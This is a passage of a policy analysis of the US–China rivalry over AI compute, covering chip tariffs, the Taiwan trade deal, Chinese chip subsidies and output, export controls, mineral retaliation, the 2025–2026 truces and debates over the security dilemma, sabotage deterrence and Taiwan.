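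The threat of a wider tariff gives chipmakers a stronger incentive to build in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said those that do not would probably face a rate of 100%. The government had not published a review of the data-centre exemption by late August 2026, almost two months after it was due. In September Lutnick said a broad tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

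Taiwan reached a trade deal with the United States in January, a day after Trump announced the narrow tariff. Its companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chips, energy and AI, and its government promised to guarantee another $250 billion of credit. Hunnicutt reported in *U.S. and Taiwan reach trade deal* that the investment total included $100 billion TSMC had already pledged in 2025. In return, a chipmaker expanding in the United States can import up to 2.5 times its new capacity without the extra tariffs during construction. A company building a factory for 20,000 wafers a month could import 50,000 a month from Taiwan free of those tariffs.

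The two governments describe the deal's purpose differently. Lutnick wants to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain and production to the United States. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said the deal was "not supply-chain relocation" but a way for Taiwanese industry to grow abroad, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Taiwan says it will lead ‘democratic’ high-tech supply chain with US* (2026). Both could get what they want only if the industry grew enormously. If every existing factory in Taiwan stayed open, the United States would need new ones with two-thirds of Taiwan's capacity to reach 40% of the combined total. Many Taiwanese see the chip industry as part of the island's protection against China and do not want other countries to depend on it less.

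In July 2026 TSMC raised its pledged U.S. investment by $100 billion, to $265 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). In September Taiwan's economics ministry said Taiwanese companies planned to invest a further $20 billion in the U.S., mainly in chips and AI servers, according to the Taipei Times' *Taiwan firms plan new US investment* (2026). Companies have good reason to announce large sums while a tariff decision is pending, so finished factories are a better measure of what the deal has achieved.

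### Land and power for data centres

The US government also helps companies find somewhere to run the chips. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts and to open federal land to them. The Energy Department then chose four of its own sites, including the Idaho National Laboratory and Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where developers could build data centres alongside power plants. Offering land and faster permits costs taxpayers much less than subsidising a chip factory, and it addresses a bottleneck, since a new power line can need approval from many landowners and regulators. But it doesn't reduce dependence on Taiwan, and each new data centre needs more Taiwanese chips.

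### China's funds and rules on domestic chips

China's government began paying for a domestic chip industry long before the CHIPS Act. Its national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, buys shares in chipmakers and their suppliers. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $48 billion) in 2024. Local governments and state banks have put in a lot more.

The memory maker CXMT is an example of how patient subsidies can pay off. It started in Hefei in 2016 with government money and lost money for years. In the third quarter of 2026, it made a profit of 54.4 billion yuan ($8.1 billion) and had 9% of world revenue from DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). CXMT also raised 66.6 billion yuan on the Shanghai stock exchange in July, so it probably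 needs subsidies much less than it did. But the worldwide memory shortage has helped a great deal, and the company's finances could worsen once prices fall.

China's plan for the electronics industry in 2026–2030 makes chips the top industrial priority and covers every stage from design software to packaging. In Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan*, the Beijing analyst Zhang Xiaorong named lithography machines, design software and high-end materials as the main weak points. This admission is notable because Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper.

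Money for factories is of limited use if customers prefer Nvidia, so the government has also created demand for Chinese chips. In late 2025 it reportedly told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Thubron's *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers* reports that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders, though it was unclear whether this applied in every province. In May 2026 two state security bodies approved nine Chinese AI chips, including models from Huawei and Alibaba, for government agencies and state companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*. These rules give chipmakers a reason to invest, but they can't increase supply until new factories open, so for now Huawei chips that go to state data centres are unavailable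 to companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Some local governments also subsidise electricity. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, which take more power to do the same work. Power is already cheap in Inner Mongolia, where computing centres pay about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, against 0.76–0.80 yuan around Beijing and Shanghai, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*. For a chip that uses one kilowatt all year, including cooling, the difference saves about 3,900 yuan ($570), only 3% of the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for Huawei's Ascend 950.

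### The national computing network

In February 2022, China began East Data, West Computing, a programme to serve users in the east from data centres in the west. The government now wants to join the country's data centres into one network. In June 2026, planners were drafting a scheme to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on the network over five years, with at least 80% of the technology from Chinese suppliers, according to The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*. State companies such as China Mobile would run most of the sites. The five-year total is less than half of what the biggest American technology companies planned to spend in 2026 alone, although construction is cheaper in China and the Chinese figure excludes private companies.

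Liu Yunjie, a leading Chinese network engineer, called computing power "a matter of national security" in the Communist Party journal Qiushi in October 2026 (translated in Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*). He argues that China can't copy the West's reliance on better chips while foreign governments block its access to them, so it should link the chips it has instead. Ordinary networks are too unreliable for this. Liu says that losing more than 0.5% of data packets halves the efficiency of a transfer. In Chinese tests with a better network, training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart reportedly reached 98% of the efficiency of a single cluster.

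If that result holds for large training runs, China could gather enough chips for a frontier model without putting them all in one building. But a network only makes better use of existing chips, and the government controls a small share of them. At the end of 2025 its national platform could allocate 110,000 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second), according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*. The country's total AI computing capacity was 1.59 million petaflops, about 14 times as much.

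If the official total counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese AI statistics normally do, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far from the two million that Americans have estimated. China's telecoms plan sets a target about six times as high for 2030, or 9,800 exaflops, according to City News Service's *China's Telecom Blueprint Pairs 6G Ambitions With AI Infrastructure Push*. That would equal roughly 10 million H100s and require growth of 44% a year. The world's stock has been growing 2.6-fold a year, and Nvidia alone expects to produce more than twice China's 2030 target in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. Chinese companies may well beat the target, but it doesn't look like a plan to overtake the United States.

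### What Chinese factories can make

Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million of the 4 million AI chips delivered in China in 2025, or 41%, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei made about half of these. Its expected output of 1.5 million chips in 2026 overstates China's progress towards self-sufficiency, because most of the chips depend on foreign memory or have no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates the mix as follows.

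| Huawei chip, 2026 | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM. Chinese companies had bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the US restrictions of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output in 2028 would equal about one million H100s. That would be hardly more than in 2026 and roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

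CXMT is the main hope for filling the gap. It planned to begin limited production of HBM3E in late 2026 even though only 20–30% of its chips worked, compared with about 70% at SK hynix, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. At a 25% yield, a factory has to process 2.8 times as many wafers as one at 70% to produce the same number of working chips. In tests, CXMT's product also performed more like the previous generation. Huawei and three other Chinese designers have raised their AI chip prices by 20–50% as memory has become more expensive.

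Processors are another problem because SMIC has no EUV machines and has to print fine patterns in several passes with older equipment. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. An Ascend chip takes around eight months from blank wafer to finished product, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC.

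Low yields also limit how large a chip SMIC can make. If defects fall randomly on a wafer, then

share of working chips = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²).

If silicon has 0.3 defects per square centimetre, 14% of pieces measuring 6.65 square centimetres, the size in Huawei's 910C, will work, compared with 30% of pieces measuring 4 square centimetres, the size in the Ascend 950. Huawei probably chose smaller pieces for the 950 because it expected to depend on SMIC instead of TSMC. The smaller size helps to explain the chip's lower TPP.

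Analysts disagree about whether SMIC has enough capacity. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that it could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, though 20,000 would be enough to make millions of Ascend processors. Tom's Hardware still considers capacity a big constraint, because phone chips and other companies' AI chips compete for it. Both could be right, since Huawei can have as many processors as its limited memory supply supports while smaller companies wait for capacity.

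Huawei says its next chip, the Ascend 960, is nine months ahead of schedule and will be ready in early 2027, and that customers have installed over 1,000 large systems built from Ascend 910C chips (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026). China's memory supply should also improve a lot by 2030. On optimistic assumptions, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could then produce the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s a year, less than a fifth of the output Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028.

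Morgan Stanley, meanwhile, expects Chinese suppliers to meet 76% of China's demand for AI chips by 2030. The two forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because a country can make most of the chips it buys and still have far less computing power than its rival.

### Whether US controls sped this up

Jensen Huang and other critics say that export controls backfired by forcing China to develop chips it would otherwise have bought. Testing this claim requires estimating what China would have done without the controls.

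Chinese leaders wanted a chip industry before the October 2022 controls, and much of the programme was already under way. The Big Fund dates from 2014, and planners of the Made in China 2025 strategy wanted Chinese companies to meet 70% of the country's chip demand by 2025. CXMT started in 2016, Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019, and the national computing programme began eight months before the controls. By July 2022 analysts had found a 7-nanometre SMIC processor in a cryptocurrency-mining machine.

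But China had already had several warnings from Washington. The United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, restricted sales to Huawei in 2019 and stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips in 2020. Some of what China did before October 2022 was therefore a response to American pressure, and a comparison that treats that date as the start of the pressure will miss it.

State spending rose after 2022, but the Big Funds don't suggest that it rose much faster than before. The second fund was 47% larger than the first. At the same growth rate, the third would have raised 300 billion yuan, but it raised 344 billion, about 15% more. Three funds are weak evidence of a trend, and these figures leave out local subsidies.

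The effect on customers was much larger. Companies such as Alibaba and Tencent now send Huawei work that would once have gone to Nvidia, and Huawei's engineers can learn from the problems that arise. Epoch AI thinks this could become a cycle of steady improvement but has barely begun. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run.

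US controls on memory and chipmaking machines have had the opposite effect, by making it harder for Chinese factories to meet the new demand. Without American restrictions, Huawei could probably still have its processors made by TSMC and buy memory from South Korea. It would sell better chips but face more competition from Nvidia. China's industry would then be more capable but less self-sufficient, so whether the controls backfired depends partly on whether people are judging capability or self-sufficiency.

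Market share is a particularly misleading measure of progress. In 2025 China received about 2.35 million foreign AI chips and 1.65 million Chinese ones. If the foreign supply had been half as large and Chinese output the same, the Chinese share would have been 58% instead of 41%. Output, yield and performance are better evidence.

Even output figures can be hard to interpret. Maruccia reports in *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers* that CXMT could process 40,000 wafers a month in 2020 and should reach 350,000–375,000 by the end of 2026. (The 720,000 in the title is a quarterly figure for late 2025, or 240,000 a month.) But memory prices soared over the same period, so CXMT would have had good reason to expand even without subsidies.

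Researchers could get better evidence by comparing restricted chips with simpler ones that the United States did not restrict. China has also expanded quickly in simple chips, electric cars and solar panels, where it had state support and a large home market but faced no comparable US export controls. If production of restricted chips grew no faster than production in these industries did at a similar stage, the controls probably added little to that growth. Researchers could also study hiring and equipment orders at Chinese chipmakers around each US announcement, much as the CHIPS Act working paper did for American companies. Washington blocked sales of the H20 in 2025 and then allowed them again, which would be an obvious test if Beijing had not soon begun discouraging purchases.

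Until someone does this work, the most likely account is that the controls greatly increased demand for Chinese AI chips, increased state spending somewhat and reduced what Chinese factories could make. Huawei's dependence on foreign memory in 2026 counts against the claim that the controls have already made China self-sufficient sooner than it would have been without them. The balance could change in the 2030s if Chinese companies learn to make the machines they lack. SMIC's record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026 shows how much business has moved to domestic factories. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that industry observers considered the shift irreversible whether Washington tightened or relaxed its controls.

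### Europe, Japan and India

Most other governments can't realistically expect to lead in both chips and AI, and mainly want reliable access to enough computing power. The AI Diffusion Rule gave them a reason to worry even about a friendly supplier, because it would have capped sales to India and several EU members, including Poland.

The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 aimed to attract €43 billion of public and private investment and raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. In 2025, EU auditors predicted that the share would reach only 11.7%. In July of that year, Intel cancelled a planned €30 billion factory in Germany. For AI, the European Commission has proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Together, the five would have about as many chips as the United Arab Emirates once discussed importing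 in a single year. Europe would own the buildings and decide who used them, but would probably buy most of the chips from American companies.

Japan is more ambitious. It helped pay for a TSMC factory in Kumamoto that makes older types of chip, and TSMC is building a more advanced one next door. Japan is also trying to return to the most advanced chipmaking itself through Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 that uses IBM technology. By 2025 the government had committed about 1.7 trillion yen to Rapidus, which aimed to begin mass production in 2027. The Kumamoto factories are the safer investment because TSMC already has customers and experience. Rapidus would give Japan more independence if it succeeded, but it has to find customers willing to trust a new company with their most important products.

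India spends much less and concentrates on access to chips. Its IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, pays part of the cost when researchers and start-ups rent AI chips from private data centres. By late 2025 the programme had about 38,000 chips, at an average price of less than a dollar an hour. India also subsidises chip factories, but the largest, a Tata plant in Gujarat, is designed for 28-nanometre and older processes, which are unsuitable for advanced AI chips. The rental scheme lets small companies train models without buying hardware, but it depends on American companies continuing to supply the data centres.

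## Retaliation, bargaining and the risk of conflict

A country that rents American chips has to worry that Washington might cut it off. American manufacturers had the same worry about China in 2025, when China held back rare-earth elements, metals used in powerful magnets for cars, robots and missiles. The United States therefore has to weigh the benefits of a lead in compute against China's response. So far China has responded with export bans and threats, but some strategists fear sabotage or war.

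### Hubs and the power to cut others off

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that dependence between countries is often lopsided. Many scholars of trade had argued that countries which depend on each other have little to gain from threats, because both would suffer. Large networks tend to develop hubs, which have far more connections than other points. A government with legal authority over a hub can cut an adversary off (the *chokepoint effect*) and watch what passes through (the *panopticon effect*, named after a prison design in which one guard can see every cell).

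A government with authority over a hub also needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. In finance, the United States and its allies could make the bank messaging system SWIFT hand over information and exclude a country, if they agreed with each other. On the internet, the US government could get information from American companies without allied consent, but it had no institutions for cutting other countries out.

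Rented compute was a similar case until the November 2026 rule on remote access, which requires foreign data centres to identify their customers and limits what they can provide to Chinese customers.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, two of the scholars Farrell and Newman criticised, expected other hubs to appear and such imbalances to shrink. Farrell and Newman thought the imbalances would last, but also raised the problem of "potential overuse" and asked how targeted states would respond. China responded partly by building its own chip industry and partly by using hubs it already had.

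### China's controls on minerals

In 2025 China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to US government estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. It also supplied about 80% of US imports of rare-earth metals and compounds, according to the Washington Examiner's *The ‘countermeasures’ Trump could use against China in latest trade battle*. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use several of these materials.

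The table sets out the main moves in order.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Restricts memory and more chipmaking machines | Bans exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US |
| April 2025 | Announces worldwide tariffs and restricts the H20 | Puts export controls on seven rare earths |
| June–July 2025 | Promises licences for the H20 | Agrees to resume rare-earth exports |
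| September–October 2025 | Extends export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Announces much broader rare-earth controls |
| November 2025 | Suspends the subsidiaries rule for a year and cuts tariffs | Suspends the October controls and the December 2024 ban |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access to chips | Threatens countermeasures but extends the pause on its mineral ban |

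The rare-earth controls hurt American industry within weeks. China stayed in the agreement reached in Geneva in May 2025 but was slow to issue export licences, and some US manufacturers began shutting down operations, according to CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*. The US government responded with new export curbs. Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks* reported that officials were using these curbs to get the licences and did not seem to intend them to last. In June, negotiators in London agreed on a framework for resuming shipments.

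Chip controls work much more slowly than restrictions on rare-earth magnets, which can stop a car factory as soon as its stock runs out. But China's advantage may be easier to erode, since other countries have rare-earth deposits and can build refineries, while no company outside the Netherlands has sold an EUV machine. If so, China has reason to use its leverage before other suppliers are ready, and the United States has reason to avoid conflict until then.

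### The Busan truce

The next round was bigger. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by blacklisted companies, to stop blacklisted companies from buying through subsidiaries. The change affected about 20,000 Chinese companies, according to WireScreen figures in 24 Канал's *Пекин выиграл год паузы*. On 9 October, China announced rare-earth controls that applied worldwide.

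Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, three weeks later. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists what each government promised. China would suspend the October controls, issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, buy soybeans and end its investigations of American chip companies. The United States would suspend the subsidiaries rule and its new port fees for a year and cut its tariffs by ten percentage points. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States suspended the subsidiaries rule in return for China's pause on rare earth controls.

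So the bargain covered at least one technology control, but apparently not the best chips. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed semiconductors and that Nvidia would talk to China about exports, but that the most advanced systems had not come up, according to Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι*.

China had eased its export restrictions but kept the means to tighten them again. The White House was too optimistic when it claimed that the licences amounted to the "de facto removal" of every such Chinese control since 2023. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA in *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China's general licensing requirements remained, as did its ban on exports to US military users. A year after Busan, rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the 2025 escalation, according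 to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

### The three summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Shanghai scholar Shen Dingli said in Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) that at the first meeting China wanted jet engines, semiconductors and a change in US policy on Taiwan. But according to The Standard's *Chip export controls not major topic in China talks*, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides had not discussed chip controls at the bilateral meeting. He called it China's "sovereign decision" whether to import the H200s that Washington had already approved. The White House announced that China would address shortages of yttrium, scandium and other minerals, but S&P Global (2026) noted that Beijing's statements did not mention this promise.

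In September, Greer said that the US side had excluded all export controls that are "national security issues" from negotiation. The two governments extended the Busan truce to 10 January 2027 and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Kyle Chan found the silence on chips strange, since Xi had regularly complained about the controls to President Biden. He thought that China had grown more confident in its own chips. In The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), Paul Triolo instead said that neither government would admit to progress because its public might see it as a concession. The official summaries are therefore weak evidence about what the leaders said in private.

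The November rule tested the truce. It came while Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, was under investigation over diverted chips. Bessent had been pushing for tighter rules for months. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Trump's wish for good relations with Xi had slowed the process. The government published the rule hours before Trump left for Asia, and it took effect on the day the two leaders met. US officials still insisted that controls were not negotiable. That may have been true of the controls' content, but the summits clearly affected their timing. Trump told reporters that one view in his administration was "you don't want to insult China".

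China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. China's pause on the mineral ban was about to expire, so it could easily have retaliated by letting the pause lapse. Instead, it extended the pause to 27 January 2027. By then Huang was returning to Nvidia with Trump's support, which a former CIA official called reassuring to Beijing. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping the dispute over AI separate from the truce, but retained a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further. The most likely trigger is the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines, which Congress is likely to pass. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit called the act a "pretty big red line" for China.

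### Whether to trade security controls

US officials have given conflicting accounts of what the chip export controls are for. In June 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told senators there was "no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths" (Export Compliance Daily, *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China's Critical Minerals*, 2025). The same month Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, testified that the government based its controls on national security and foreign policy (WorldECR, 2025). In July Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of Nvidia's H20 that "we put [the chips] in the trade deals with the magnets", and Bessent called the restrictions a negotiating chip.

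Bessent later defended the trade by saying that H20s raised no national security issue, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Chip Arrangement Could Be Beta Test for Future Export Deals* (2025). That claim weakens the case for the original restriction, even as it helps justify the sale, because if the chip was harmless in August, American companies had lost sales since April to give the United States a bargaining position.

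A better defence is that missiles and fighter jets need rare-earth magnets, so a government might reasonably give up a minor control to get them. Both the loss and the gain would then concern security, and the deal could be judged by whether the magnets were worth the control given up. Rhodium Group read the H20 reversal as an implicit admission that Chinese pressure worked. On that reading, the United States made a concession to regain a supply it had had a few months earlier.

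Opponents of using export controls as leverage worry about its effect on future bargaining. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) argued that it erodes the controls' credibility and blurs economic and security priorities. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi objected similarly to the government's share of H20 revenue, saying in Fortune (2025) that it made security principles look "negotiable for the right fee". But the law that the committee's Democrats quoted also allows controls that significantly further US foreign policy, so using a control in diplomacy is not obviously improper.

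It is difficult to use the same export control for both bargaining and security. China will make concessions to have a control lifted only if it believes Washington would lift it, but the Dutch and Japanese governments will not give up their companies' sales for a control they expect Washington to trade away. Chatham House adds that frequent reversals make it hard for allies to plan their own industries and give them a reason to rely less on American technology. If China finds that a mineral ban can get a chip control suspended, it has an incentive to prepare more bans, and American officials have a matching incentive to invent controls they can later give away.

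Suspensions do less damage than permanent sales. At Busan each government suspended its measure and could restore it if the other cheated. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reported that BIS has since extended the pause on the subsidiaries rule to 10 January 2027. But blacklisted companies can keep buying through their subsidiaries during the pause, and what they buy will still work after it ends.

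### The security dilemma

A state that arms itself for protection can frighten its neighbour into arming too, and both may end up less safe. The political scientist John Herz named this the *security dilemma* in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Compute is hard to classify as defensive or offensive, because a country can use the same chips to find flaws in its own software or in someone else's. It is less clear whether AI favours attackers, since defenders can also use it to fix flaws.

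The dilemma applies to denying a rival technology as well as to arming. Jake Sullivan, who as Biden's national security adviser had called for the largest possible lead, discussed this in 2025 with Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Labenz said that the justification for the controls had drifted from keeping chips out of weapons, to stopping China from training frontier models, to making sure the United States could run ten times as many AI workers. He added that an ordinary Chinese person might conclude that the United States wanted to deny them an AI doctor.

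Sullivan answered that this was neither the aim nor the likely effect, and that military-civil fusion makes it impossible to sell chips to China for use only in hospitals. That is a fair account of American motives, but the dilemma remains. Chinese officials can't see the motives behind the restrictions, and a government trying to hold China down would also want the largest possible lead.

The theory assumes that both states mainly want to be safe, but Sullivan thinks China wants more. He points to its military build-up, its stated ambition to surpass the United States and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that planted malware in American water, power and pipeline systems. If China would do these things whatever Washington did, selling it chips would win little goodwill. The trade war offers some evidence that China is instead responding to American actions. Joe Mazur of the consultancy Trivium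 China described Beijing's strategy as "never striking first but always striking back" in Macao News' *Xi-Trump summit yields results in South Korea*, and the mineral controls of December 2024, April 2025 and October 2025 each followed an American move. But a country that only retaliates in trade can still have large military ambitions.

### The fear of an early strike

A state that expects to grow weaker may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. The political scientist James Fearon explained this as a problem of trust: the rising state cannot bind itself to be generous once it is strong. In a simple version, the declining state gains from attacking now if

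(chance of winning now − chance of winning later) × value of the stakes > cost of war.

Suppose a state has stakes worth 100 in a dispute, and a war would do it damage worth 30. If falling behind in AI would cut its chance of winning from 50% to 40%, attacking early preserves only 10 in expected value, so it should wait. If its chance would instead fall to 5%, attacking early preserves 45, which is more than the damage from war, and war becomes tempting. Between nuclear powers, the damage could far exceed the stakes, and then no decline would justify an attack.

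The risk of conflict depends heavily on how much power Chinese leaders expect AI to bring. If they expect it to spread gradually through factories and hospitals, a lag of some months is no reason for war. If they accept the threshold argument, that the first country to reach some level of AI can keep its lead, they have much more to fear from falling behind. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence, wins". American officials who use this argument to justify chip controls also give China its strongest reason to resist those controls by force.

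Labenz raised the precedent of Japan, which attacked Pearl Harbor after the US oil embargo left it with a limited window to act. Sullivan rejected the comparison. He had seen no sign that China had decided it must go to war over chips, and the controls covered only the most advanced chips, unlike a full oil embargo. He added that China restricted exports too, and nobody thought its mineral controls would drive the United States to attack. He also noticed that people who warn of another Pearl Harbor often say the controls don't work, and he thought China largely believed they didn't.

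The last point is the most persuasive, and Chan's view that Beijing has become more confident in its own chips supports it. But it is awkward for supporters of controls to rely on, because it makes peace depend partly on China believing that the controls will fail. It also doesn't answer Labenz, who thinks the controls work, at least for now. The comparison with minerals is weaker still, because although a mineral shortage hurts American factories, few Americans expect it to leave their country permanently inferior.

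### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state that feared a rival's AI project might attack the project instead of starting a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a system of deterrence based on this idea. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

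Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the threshold argument that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, and one that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore try to stop any such project. They could spy on it, quietly corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply with malware or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Large data centres are hard to hide or protect. If every government knows that a bid for dominance would provoke sabotage, none should make one. To keep small incidents from growing into war, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make clear which actions would bring which response, and to build data centres away from cities.

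Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation were among those who doubted the nuclear comparison. Under mutual assured destruction, a country that does nothing is safe, and countries retaliate only after an attack. MAIM requires a government to strike first, based on intelligence about what a rival's computers might soon achieve. The victim could easily treat a missile strike on its data centre as the start of a war, whatever the attacker had announced beforehand.

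Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers that states could not reliably tell when to act, because there is no agreed sign of imminent superintelligence as unmistakable as a missile launch. METR's study of Anthropic supports this objection. Even with access to internal data, METR could only roughly estimate how much AI was speeding up research. A foreign spy service might miss a dangerous project or sabotage a harmless one. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja have replied that deterrence can work with imperfect information, since a developer who knows that rivals are watching has reason to be cautious.

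Sabotage would also probably delay a rival only by months. A developer can keep copies of its weights and spread training over several sites, as Chinese engineers are trying to do. An attack that destroys chips leaves the algorithms intact, and better algorithms account for much of the recent progress in AI. A delay of months could be enough to deter a government that was counting on a short lead, but the saboteur might have to repeat the attack, with more risk each time.

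MAIM is also hard to reconcile with a policy of seeking the largest possible lead. It works best when both countries have similar AI capabilities and are equally vulnerable to sabotage. As the United States gets further ahead, China has more reason to resort to sabotage and less to lose if Washington retaliates in kind.

### Taiwan

China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. Most advanced chips are made on the island, so a war there could change the balance of computing power more than any export control.

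Many Taiwanese count on their chip industry for protection, because a war would probably stop the factories and hurt China along with everyone else. Chip denial weakens that protection. If TSMC is barred from making AI chips for Chinese companies, China loses less when the factories stop, while the United States loses as much as before. The technology writer Ben Thompson has warned of this effect. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has the equivalent of 20 million H100s and China has two million, and that the loss of Taiwan stops the United States from adding more while China makes another million a year. After two years China would have four million, and the American lead would have fallen from tenfold to fivefold.

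That example makes war look more attractive than it would be. The United States would still get some chips from Arizona and South Korea. China would probably lose foreign memory chips, parts for its chipmaking machines, and the many unrestricted chips that TSMC still makes for Chinese phones and cars. The loss of trade in everything else would far outweigh any gain in the compute ratio.

China might instead hope to capture the factories. In 2022 Chen Wenling, chief economist at a state-backed Chinese think tank, said China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. But the factories would be of little use without Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and the engineers who run them. In 2021 Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own factories to make an invasion less appealing.

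Denial could also make war less likely. If AI matters as much in battle as BIS believes, keeping the Chinese military short of it lowers the odds of a successful invasion. By Fearon's logic, though, the same policy could make an early invasion more tempting if Chinese leaders thought their chances would soon get worse.

Nobody has good evidence on how these effects balance. China's claim to Taiwan is far older than the chip industry, and its leaders press it in political terms. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Xi asked the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and that Trump said he did not support its independence. Chips are more likely to affect when a war starts, or how the United States responds, than to cause one. American chip factories would make the United States less vulnerable, but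 they might also give it less reason to defend Taiwan.

### Managing the rivalry

Sullivan's answer to these dangers is for the United States to "compete like hell" with China and talk to it constantly, so that competition does not turn into conflict. He expects no final victory for either country and opposes making regime change in China a goal of US policy. The Biden administration took this approach in its last years, opening talks with China on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

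The record partly supports his approach. The two governments kept talking through successive rounds of chip controls, and China has so far responded to the November 2026 rule only with a warning. But diplomacy did not prevent the escalation of 2025, and the truce came only after each side had shown that it could hurt the other. Former Biden officials say that Chinese negotiators in Geneva tied progress on AI safety to the removal of the chip controls. According to Greer, the Chinese side did not raise the controls when Bessent discussed AI safety with Vice-Premier He Lifeng in September 2026, which made it easier to agree on the channel for AI incidents.

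The truce expires on 10 January 2027, a week after a new Congress under Democratic control convenes. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects relations to become more "tit-for-tat" after that, and China to restrict rare earths again. Guo Shan of Hutong Research thinks talks on AI safety have already become less likely, because Chinese officials can see the fight inside the Trump administration and don't know whom to talk to.
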